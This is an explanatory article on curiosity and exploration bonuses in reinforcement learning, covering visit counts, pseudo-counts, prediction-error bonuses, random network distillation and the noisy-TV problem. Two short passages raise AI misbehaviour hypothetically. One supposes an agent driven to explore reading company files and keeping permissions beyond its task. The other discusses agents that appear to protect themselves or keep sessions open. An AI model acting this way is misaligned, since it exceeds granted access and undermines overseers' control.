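# Curiosity, exploration bonuses and information-gain drives in reinforcement learning agents

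## Why agents need a reason to explore

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots and, more recently, to refine large language models. But a program can learn only from the scores it receives, and in many tasks an untrained program receives none. Designers often add a second score for reaching something new, surprising or informative. Researchers call this intrinsic reward or, more loosely, curiosity.

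### A robot in a corridor

A robot might have to pass through a corridor of twenty rooms to fetch a parcel. Each room has two doors. One leads onward, and the other leads outside and ends the attempt. The parcel is behind the onward door of the last room.

The robot's control program is the agent, and everything it deals with is the environment. The state is the agent's current situation, here the room the robot is in, and an action is the choice of a door. An episode is one attempt, from the first room to the end. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. For example, "always take the left door" is a policy. The agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching the parcel and 0 for everything else. This is an extrinsic reward because it comes from the task the designers want done.

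Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards still to come. Most designers discount the later ones, multiplying by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 0.99, a parcel fetched on the twentieth action adds about 0.83 to the return calculated from the first room. When γ is 0.9, it adds about 0.14. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so the parcel adds nothing to the return until the agent reaches the last door.

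To earn a high return, an agent must choose at every step between using what it knows and finding out more. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) illustrates this with a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Trying every machine equally often wastes money on the bad ones, but settling early on the machine that has paid best so far may mean never finding a better one. The usual simple compromise, called ε-greedy, is to take a random action with a small probability ε, perhaps 5%, and otherwise take the action that looks best. This works well enough when almost every action brings some reward.

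### Why random exploration fails

A task reward is sparse when it is so rare that random behaviour almost never finds it. Suppose a robot must choose the correct one of two doors in each of twenty rooms, and is rewarded only if it gets through them all. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With thirty rooms, the probability is about one in a billion. Until the first success, every episode returns zero, so the agent cannot tell a run that reached room nineteen from one that ended at the first door. The greedy part of ε-greedy does not help either, because no action yet looks better than any other.

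Moerland and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, trained agents on a chain of this kind, with the correct action chosen at random for each state. The ε-greedy agent did not learn at all, even on the shortest chain. Agents that accounted for their uncertainty about the value of each action did learn, though they too struggled at a length of 100. But when the correct action was the same in every state, ε-greedy solved the problem. A neural network that learns to favour "right" in one state tends to favour it in the others. The exponential odds therefore apply to chains without any pattern, and most real tasks have some pattern.

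In 1991 Whitehead proved that, for a class of problem-solving tasks, the number of observations a standard learning algorithm needs with ε-greedy exploration grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal, according to *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016).

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) makes the example harsher by adding a penalty for the journey. The agent steers a boat down a grid of N by N cells, going left or right at each row. A chest in the far corner is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that maximises expected reward never goes there, because the chest is worth zero on average and the trip is penalised. Rewarding the agent for what its next action will reveal does not help much, because once it knows which action means "right"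 in the starting cell, moving right from there again brings a penalty and no new information. Random deviations eventually get the boat to the chest, but this takes about 2ᴺ episodes, which is more than a quadrillion for N = 50.

Yet the problem is easy for an agent that goes right whenever it knows how and guesses otherwise. It opens the chest within N episodes, because in each episode it learns the way out of at least one more cell. It accepts small losses now to learn something it can discover only several moves later. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, and the gap between N and 2ᴺ episodes is the main reason to want it.

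Researchers' standard example of a hard exploration problem is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The first level has 24 rooms, six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door. A player who uses the keys on the easy doors for points has none left for the two doors that block the end of the level.

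Burda and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with and without a bonus for novelty. The agent averaged about 2,500 points without the bonus and 8,152 with it, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without access to the game's score, still found more than half of the rooms.

### The general recipe

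A small reward for each correct door would make the corridor task trivial, but the designer would already need to know which doors are correct to write that reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, similarly note that in navigation, rewarding an agent for its progress along the shortest path requires computing that path, which is the original problem. Hand-written rewards also tend to contain mistakes that the agent exploits.

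An intrinsic reward avoids this because it needs no knowledge of the task. A program computes it from the agent's own experience, for example from how unfamiliar the present state is. The common recipe, as Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write it, adds the two:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The coefficient β sets how much novelty is worth in units of task reward. If β is zero, the agent goes back to searching blindly. If it is too large, the agent earns more reward by wandering than by fetching the parcel. An intrinsic reward that draws the agent towards unfamiliar things is called an exploration bonus.

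Suppose the robot now receives a small reward for each room it has seldom entered. It is rewarded as soon as it gets through the first door, so it learns to choose that door and can then easily reach the next unfamiliar room. If it remembered every door perfectly, it would make at most one mistake per room and reach the parcel by the twenty-first attempt at the latest, and by the eleventh on average. Neural networks learn more slowly than that, but the training needed now grows in proportion to the length of the corridor instead of doubling with every room.

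The bonus also differs from ordinary reward in that it changes as the agent learns. The parcel is worth 1 on every visit, but the bonus for entering a room shrinks once the agent has been there. Designers rely on the bonus fading until only the task reward remains, though whether it does depends on how they compute it.

Training a policy on an exploration bonus is no longer the strongest approach to *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game at once and keep restarting them from the most promising position found so far. When positions have equal scores, they choose the least familiar one. They then train a policy on the game's own score, using the discovered routes as a guide. Their policies average 196,312 points. The search failed when they removed the measure of novelty, but that measure is never part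 of the reward that trains the final policy. The method requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot.

The agent in Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses intrinsic rewards to learn a set of reusable skills, while the network that decides when to use them learns from the task reward. Designers can therefore choose which parts of an agent learn from exploration rewards, and that choice affects how much the final policy depends on those rewards.

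### What more data can and cannot remove

Rewarding an agent for finding the unfamiliar or the surprising requires deciding which kinds of surprise are worth rewarding. A coin shows why this is difficult.

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is on average, usually in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is about 0.47 bits if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and zero if it has two heads.

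If a coin is drawn at random from a drawer that holds equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins, the chance of heads on the first flip is 75%, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits. About 0.31 bits of this comes from not knowing which coin was drawn. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more flips would remove it. The other 0.5 bits is aleatoric uncertainty, the average randomness of the coins themselves, which remains no matter how many times the coin is flipped.

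Suppose the first flip comes up tails. The coin must be fair, so no epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next flip now has an entropy of 1 bit, more than before. An agent rewarded for prediction error would therefore earn more from the coin now than it did at the start, although it has nothing left to learn from it. Burda and colleagues give the coin flip as one example of such a trap, along with a television showing static, which gave the noisy-TV problem its name. A good exploration signal should respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore randomness that learning cannot reduce, but raw prediction error mixes the two.

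### Three things called curiosity

When people call an agent curious, they may be talking about its training reward, its behaviour or its goals. These are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

Anyone who can read the training code can check whether the reward included a curiosity term. The term influences the policy during training, but the trained policy can run without any program computing a bonus.

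An observer can see curious behaviour when a trained policy heads for unfamiliar places or keeps handling objects it doesn't need. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous things, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This explanation is sufficient without assuming that the agent likes danger. Agents can also behave this way without a bonus for novelty. Those built by Osband and colleagues have no such bonus in their reward, and explore by acting on randomly drawn but plausible guesses about how valuable each action is.

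An agent has knowledge as a goal only if it pursues knowledge for its own sake and will give up other things to get it. A curiosity term in the reward does not establish this, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well on the combined reward, and several different policies can produce the same behaviour. For example, a robot trained with a novelty bonus might look into every new room out of a learned habit, with no particular aim. It might look because rooms often contain parcels, or because it pursues knowledge for its own sake. Nobody could tell these explanations apart during training. They predict different behaviour only when looking requires giving something up and what the robot would learn is of no use for the task.

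Philosophers call a goal terminal if an agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it as a means to something else. Aubret and colleagues give the example of one student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade. Their behavior usually looks the same. They also describe a child who studies without being told to, in order to get a job one day. The child's motivation is internal, but studying is still an instrumental goal.

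The distinction matters because information is useful for almost any goal. An agent that can learn something without giving anything up, and uses it well, should expect to do at least as well as before, whatever its goal. We should therefore expect capable agents to seek information as a means, whether or not their training includes a bonus for it. The boat in Osband's grid does this when the expected reward makes the trip to the chest worthwhile, but it would have no reason to go if opening the chest could never affect its reward.

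An agent with a terminal drive to explore would make the trip anyway and, in the grid, lose a hundredth of a point. If the agent had access to a company's files, the same drive would give it a reason to read documents and keep permissions that its task does not require, even after the task was finished. Animals give us some reason to take seriously the possibility that an agent could acquire such a drive. Aubret and colleagues describe curiosity as bringing no immediate evolutionary advantage but leading to skills that do, so selection for something useful seems to have produced animals that want to know things for no further reason. The use of an exploration bonus does not by itself show whether training can produce the same drive in an artificial agent.

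## Choosing a novelty signal: visit counts and prediction errors

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching something unfamiliar, so its designer needs a way to measure unfamiliarity. Most designers use either a visit count, which is the number of times the agent has been in a state, or a prediction error, which is the difference between a model's forecast and what the agent then observed. For a robot in a corridor of twenty rooms, the two hardly differ, since a program can keep a table of the rooms and a model soon learns to predict what is in each one. The choice matters when the agent sees the world through a camera or a game screen and almost never receives the same image twice.

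### Why the bonus falls with the square root of the count

The standard count bonus is

bonus = β/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has been in a state, or has tried a given action there, and β sets the size of the payment. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred.

The bonus has a square root because when an agent averages N noisy samples of a reward, the typical error of its estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent could still be about an action. Adding it to the estimate makes the agent act as if each action were about as good as the data still allow. Each try raises N and lowers the bonus, so if an action turns out to be poor, the agent moves on to others.

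Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the bonus to a method that Strehl and Littman published in 2008. It keeps a table of the average reward and the observed next states for every action in every state. From the table it computes the value V(x) of each state x, meaning the return the agent can expect from there:

V(x) = maxₐ [ R̂(x,a) + γ E V(x′) + β/√N(x,a) ]

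Here R̂ is the average reward so far, E V(x′) is the average value of the states that followed, and the agent takes the action a with the highest total. Because the bonus is part of the value, it spreads back to earlier states. A familiar room gains value if it leads to an unfamiliar one, so the agent will cross ten familiar rooms to get there. The method has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour after a finite amount of experience.

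A bonus that falls faster loses this guarantee. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N is guaranteed to behave near-optimally. After a hundred visits, such a bonus has fallen to 0.01 while the estimate's typical error is still around 0.1, so an agent can abandon a good action after a run of bad luck.

### Pseudo-counts

A table of visit counts doesn't work well for images. If every screen differs from every other by a few pixels, the count N is almost always zero, so almost every screen gets the same bonus. The designer needs a count that also rises when the agent sees a similar screen.

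Bellemare and colleagues get one from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any observation, given the observations it has trained on. Call the probability of a screen ρ before the model trains on it, and ρ′ after the model has trained on it once more. If the model did nothing but count, and had met the screen N times in n observations, then

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Now treat N and n as unknowns. The left equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting that into the right one gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and collecting the terms in N gives

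N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the agent has seen a screen 10 times in 1,000 observations. Then ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 11/1001, or about 0.010989. The numerator is 0.01 × 990/1001 and the denominator is 0.99/1001, so N = 10, which matches the actual count. With β = 1, the bonus is 1/√10, or about 0.316.

The formula needs only the two probabilities, so it also works for models that generalise. Suppose the agent meets a new screen that resembles earlier ones, and the model gives it a probability of 0.002, rising to 0.0025 after training. The formula then returns a pseudo-count of about 4, even though the agent has never seen the screen before. If training barely changes the probability, the screen is familiar and the pseudo-count is large. If training lowers the probability, the pseudo-count is negative, so the method requires a model for which this never happens.

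Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real count. But it was only a fraction of the real count, and the ratio between common and rare events was also inaccurate. Pseudo-counts are therefore better for ranking states by familiarity than for measuring how often the agent has visited them.

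In *Montezuma's Revenge* they gave the agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.016 after ten visits. Most published agents at the time averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to pass reliably through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. The team also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and trained it on 60 games. With the bonus, the number of games in which the agent failed to score at least 50% higher than random play fell from 15 to 10.

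Part of the success on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from a change to how the agent learned values. Standard value learning passes information back one step at a time, so a short-lived bonus can fade before the agent has learned the way to it. Bellemare and colleagues mixed in the total reward that followed each action, which carries the bonus back much faster. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that this change greatly improved exploration in the games with the sparsest rewards.

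Ostrovski and colleagues also replaced the simple density model with a neural network, and the new agent reached a higher best score than the old one in 52 of 57 games. The theory assumes that the model learns more and more slowly, so that pseudo-counts grow in step with real ones. A neural network trained in the usual way doesn't slow down like that, so they had to scale down its learning signal on a hand-chosen schedule and set the signal to zero whenever it turned negative. The more powerful model improved exploration, but there was less theoretical reason to treat its pseudo-counts as counts.

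Hashing takes less computation to make similar screens share a count. A hash function turns each observation into a short code, and the program keeps a table of how often each code has appeared. With a locality-sensitive hash, similar inputs tend to get the same code. Tang and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2016, and Ostrovski and colleagues point out that it amounts to a pseudo-count with a very simple density model. The weakness of hashing is that the designer decides which differences matter. If the code leaves out how many keys the player holds, for example, the agent gets no novelty bonus for picking one up.

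### Novelty that starts afresh in every episode

Designers usually want the bonus to fade, but once a junction has become familiar, nothing encourages the agent to go back to it, even if it never tried most of the paths that start there. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) addresses this by also measuring novelty within each episode, using a memory that starts empty each time.

At every step a neural network turns the screen into a list of numbers. The team trains this network to work out which action led from one screen to the next, so it has little reason to encode anything the agent cannot influence. The program then finds the most similar entries in the memory, computes the bonus and stores the new entry. Leaving out a small constant, the bonus is

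bonus = 1/√(ΣK), with K = ε/(d²/m + ε)

where d is the distance to a stored entry, m is a running average of such squared distances, and ε is 0.001. An identical entry has K = 1 and so counts as a full visit. One at a typical distance has K of about 0.001 and counts for almost nothing. The sum is a pseudo-count for this episode alone.

The program multiplies the result by a factor between 1 and 5 that reflects how new the screen is across all of training. Since the factor never drops below 1, the bonus never disappears, and a policy trained on it would keep exploring forever. Badia and colleagues therefore train 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3, and report the scores of the policy with weight 0.

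After 35 billion frames, this policy averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, a game in which no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. The agent had to cross 14 rooms before its first reward. The policy with weight 0 also kept the bonus from lowering scores on easier games. On *Pong*, a version whose only policy always received the bonus scored −9.4, while the version with 32 policies scored 19.6.

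*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made three changes to this design. It added a controller that picks a policy at the start of each episode, based on which policies have recently scored well in the game. It trained the network on stretches of play twice as long, which helped the network link actions to much later rewards. It also used separate networks to estimate future game score and future bonus. The paper illustrates why with a room that is empty except for a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so an agent maximizes its score by going straight to the coin and maximizes its bonus by visiting every other cell. With a single network, even the policy with weight 0 on the bonus struggled to learn to fetch the coin when the bonus for the other policies was large. Separate networks made learning far more robust to large bonuses.

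Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last, *Skiing*. That game is hard because it penalizes missed gates only at the end, so poor exploration did not cause the agent's slow progress.

### Rewarding what a model fails to predict

Counting requires a measure of similarity between states. Prediction error, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a novelty signal in 1991, avoids this requirement by measuring how well a model has learned to predict them. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward equal to the size of the model's error. The model trains on the same experience, so its error shrinks wherever the agent spends time, and the agent must go elsewhere to keep receiving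 rewards. In another 1991 paper, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead, which is harder to compute.

Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, brought the idea to deep learning and tested it on 14 Atari games. In one, the agent must resurface from time to time. The model was bad at predicting the effects of resurfacing, so resurfacing earned a high bonus and the agent learned to do it at the right moment. On *Q\*bert* the bonus lowered the score. The model could not adapt quickly when the scene changed drastically, and almost every state then earned about the same bonus, so the bonus did not guide the agent's exploration.

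*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) argues that a good model should cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, rather than predict every pixel. Its example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict each leaf's motion, so the prediction error stays high, even though the leaves make no difference to the agent.

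Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this with three networks. An encoder φ turns each screen s into a list of 288 numbers, its features. An inverse model g looks at the features of two successive screens and guesses which action a came between them. A forward model f predicts the features of the next screen s′ from the present features and the action:

inverse model: â = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

forward model: φ̂(s′) = f(φ(s), a)

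bonus = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the predicted and actual features, and η sets the scale. Pathak and colleagues train the networks together, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model's errors and 0.2 on the forward model's. The inverse model shapes the features. Without it, the encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every screen the same features. The inverse task rules this out because the action can't be inferred from identical features. It also doesn't train the encoder to represent leaves, because they don't help to identify the action.

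The team tested the module in a nine-room 3D maze whose only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the same learning algorithm without curiosity never found it, while the version with the module found it every time. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. The team ran each method only three times, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is wide. Agents given random rewards in place of the curiosity reward never reached the vest, so adding just any extra reward is not enough.

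With no game reward at all, an agent trained on this bonus crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The agent fell in, died and collected no more bonus, so it had no sign that the level continued beyond the pit. Bonuses based on visit counts have the same limitation. Both kinds reward novelty only after the agent reaches it, so neither helps with a manoeuvre the agent never completes by chance.

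The inverse model compares neighbouring screens, so its features can also leave out anything that the agent's actions affect only after a delay. Badia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the similar network used by Never Give Up.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, gives up predicting the future. Burda and colleagues use two networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. They set the weights of the target network f at random and never change them. They train the predictor network f̂ to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

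bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but the error in predicting it still indicates novelty. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error means the screen is unlike those the agent has seen. The bonus therefore behaves much like a count, even though it is a prediction error. Because the target always gives the same output for the same screen, chance events do not make that output unpredictable in the way they do for what a forward model has to predict.

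To check that the error tracks familiarity, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. Ordinary training also did not generalise so far that the predictor matched the target on every possible input. This answered the objection that such a match, which is theoretically possible, would make the bonus vanish even for places the agent had never visited.

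RND takes few lines of code, but it depends on how its inputs and bonus are scaled. The target network cannot adapt to its inputs, so if their range is wrong, its output hardly varies from one screen to the next. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the bonus by a running measure of its spread, because the raw error varies greatly between games and over the course of training.

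Their main experiment ran 128 copies of each game in parallel, for 1.97 billion frames in total. They compared RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a version whose predictor had to forecast random features of the next screen. The average final scores were:

| Game | RND | Forward-model error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
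| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. The forward-model bonus did worse than no bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it drew the agent to a source of randomness. RND's average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to 10,070 when it was trained with 1,024 copies of the game.

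RND agents tended to play with dangerous objects in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!* When Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, many of its peaks occurred when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. A state can be rare because the agent had not found it before or because it is hard to survive there, and the bonus is high in both cases. A physical robot trained with a novelty bonus therefore needs a separate penalty for danger.

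This attraction to danger may also lower scores. Never Give Up uses RND to measure novelty over the whole of training. When Badia and colleagues removed RND from the version with one policy, the average score on *Pitfall!* rose from 9,400 to 15,200. They suggest the attraction to danger as one possible cause. Others are that many rooms look alike and that an on-screen timer makes every screen slightly new. But they ran each version only three times, and the higher score had a margin of ±9,400, so the difference may be chance.

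With a count, the designer knows that the bonus halves when the visits quadruple. RND's bonus has no such known rate of fading, because it depends on how the predictor learns. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the target noisy. At each visit to a state, the predictor trains on a fresh random draw with mean μ and variance σ². After n visits, the best it can do is output the average of the n draws, and the squared distance between that average and μ is σ²/n on average. The designer knows μ and σ, so dividing the squared distance by σ² gives an estimate of 1/n.

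The method is ordinary RND when σ = 0. Adding noise makes its prediction error shrink like a count-based bonus, at least as long as the predictor keeps fitting the data as it arrives. But the error shrinks as 1/n, which Kolter and Ng showed is too fast for a guarantee. Taking its square root would restore the slower 1/√n rate.

### Training on curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), a team that overlapped with RND's, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, *Pong* between two curious agents, two physics simulations and two 3D mazes. They used the game score only to see what the agents had learned.

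"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four ways of encoding the screen for the forward model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, produced agents that outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Features from an untrained random network did so in 70%, so most of the benefit did not require learned features. Features from a network trained to compress the screen did no better than these two and were less stable.

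Some of the agents did far more than play at random. One, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.*, found 11 levels and defeated bosses. The two *Pong* agents, which were not rewarded for winning, learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke down.

Outscoring random play is a weak test, though, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents scored lower than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity so often leads to higher scores because people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next. Offices and warehouses aren't designed this way, so there is no reason to expect curiosity to help an agent with its task there.

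The agents also learned to stay alive, although Burda and colleagues had taken care not to reward survival. If an episode ends at death and every step earns a positive reward, an agent collects more reward by living longer, whatever else it does. In *Breakout*, a constant reward for being alive is enough to produce a high score. The researchers therefore withheld the signal that an episode had ended, so the learning algorithm processed death as an ordinary step from the agent's current state to the start of the game.

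The agents avoided dying anyway, because it sent them back to the start of the game, the part they had seen most often and could predict best. In *Breakout*, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, which is much more predictable than a half-broken one. Pathak and colleagues had seen a similar effect in *Super Mario Bros.*, where their agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so, because dying early kept it from reaching new parts of the level.

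The agents here learned to survive because surviving earned them more bonus than dying did. If each death had taken them somewhere new, the same reward would have trained them to die. Anyone who finds an agent protecting itself or keeping a session open should therefore check how much reward it loses by restarting before concluding that it values survival.

### How far the gains carry over

The scores above are out of date. Agent57 reached 8,666 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 90 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a more efficient successor that reached 12,437 after 1 billion. It passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames and still used the Never Give Up bonus. The search method of Mhammedi and Cohan has since scored far higher than both. Designers can still use the older experiments to see how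 much difference a bonus makes when everything else stays the same.

Most of them are poor evidence even for that, because each new bonus tended to come with a better learning algorithm or more training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* by giving pseudo-counts, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND the same strong learning algorithm and 200 million frames of training. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was common practice, and then used those settings on other games.

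The bonuses did help on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ε-greedy agent did poorly, while the agents with bonuses reliably reached 2,500 points. The 2016 pseudo-count method scored about 5,000, as good as any newer method. On the other five hard games, no bonus had a visible advantage over ε-greedy, which was clearly ahead on *Gravitar*. On easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one case, while RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module roughly matched ε-greedy.

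The benchmark tested RND without the other techniques in the original paper, some of which contributed substantially to the result. It also trained for only 200 million frames, about a tenth as many as the original, so it could not show the benefit of a bonus that helps only after billions of frames.

Alongside Never Give Up, Badia and colleagues trained its underlying learning algorithm without a bonus and with a plain RND bonus, for 35 billion frames each. Compared with no bonus, RND raised the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* from 2,300 to 10,400 but lowered it on *Private Eye* from 32,500 to 19,500. The full Never Give Up agent reached 100,000 on *Private Eye* but scored lower than the version without a bonus on *Solaris* and *Beam Rider*. So with enough training a bonus can make a very large difference, but a good result in one game is still a poor guide to results in others.

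A designer should therefore test a bonus on the task at hand, starting with a run that uses the same learning algorithm and amount of data but no bonus. If random exploration already finds the reward, a bonus can add little and may lower the score. If it doesn't, RND is the easiest bonus to try. Pseudo-counts or hashing make more sense when the designer knows which differences between states matter, or needs the bonus to fade at a known rate. A memory that resets each episode suits tasks in which the agent must pass through familiar places many times to reach new ones.

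## Preventing attraction to noise: the noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem occurs when an agent rewarded for prediction error is attracted to random events from which it can learn nothing. For example, it can collect a bonus for every frame of static on a television. Schmidhuber (1991) described the problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, shortly after he proposed this kind of reward.

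### Why the reward never runs out

The surprise of an event, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a robot finds a fair coin and a button that always turns on a light. Its model estimates the chance that the light will come on by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives 1/2 for the first press, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third, so those presses earn 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits. The hundredth earns about 0.014. A thousand presses earn about 10 bits in total, while a thousand flips of the coin earn about 1,000.

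Lopes, Lang and colleagues, in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, split the expected surprise into two parts:

expected surprise = KL(T‖T̂) + H(T)

T is the true probabilities of the outcomes and T̂ is the model's estimates of them. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by wrong estimates, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns. The second term is the entropy of the outcome, which learning does not change. With a perfect model, the expected surprise therefore equals the entropy, which is zero for the button and 1 bit for the coin.

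Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, flipping the coin forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 bits. An agent that maximises surprise will leave the coin only for something worth more than that, and the button is worth less than 10 bits.

Chance is only one reason for a model to keep making errors. In the work that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues list four:

- **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples.
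- **Randomness.** The outcome depends on chance.
- **A model that cannot fit the facts.** It lacks some necessary information, such as which doors the player has already opened, or it is too simple.
- **Failed training.** A good model exists, but the training process does not find it.

A designer wants to reward only the first, because it shows where another visit would improve the model. The last two can trap an agent even in a world with no randomness.

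### The television and the room boundary

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in the games of their large-scale study of curiosity, so they recreated the thought experiment in a 3D maze. An agent started in the first of nine rooms and received a reward of 1 for reaching the last. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the forward model used features from an inverse model or from an untrained network, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

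In *Montezuma's Revenge* the trap was an accident. When Burda and colleagues compared RND with a forward-model bonus, they made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action. Researchers use these "sticky actions" to stop agents from memorising one fixed sequence of moves. The agent with the forward-model bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, one repeated step decides whether the next screen shows the old room or the new one, and the model has no way of telling which. In the middle of a room, the same repeated step would only shift the character slightly. This trap is why the agent scored so poorly in that comparison. The team saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*

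In both cases the agent's own actions trigger the randomness, so the agent can produce its own reward at any time. Remedies that filter out whatever the agent can't influence won't remove this randomness.

### Changing what the model has to predict

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module filters out noise by learning features that need to cover only what helps to identify the agent's last action. This fails if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture on the television, because the picture then helps to identify the action, and training encourages the encoder to represent the television.

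RND removes two of the four sources of error, because its target involves no chance and the designer can choose a target that the predictor can copy. This works for a coin, which has only two faces to learn. Static is harder because almost every frame is new. The number of possible 84-by-84 greyscale images, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 17,000 digits. RND correctly treats each new frame as unfamiliar, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus. A visit count based on raw screens has the same weakness.

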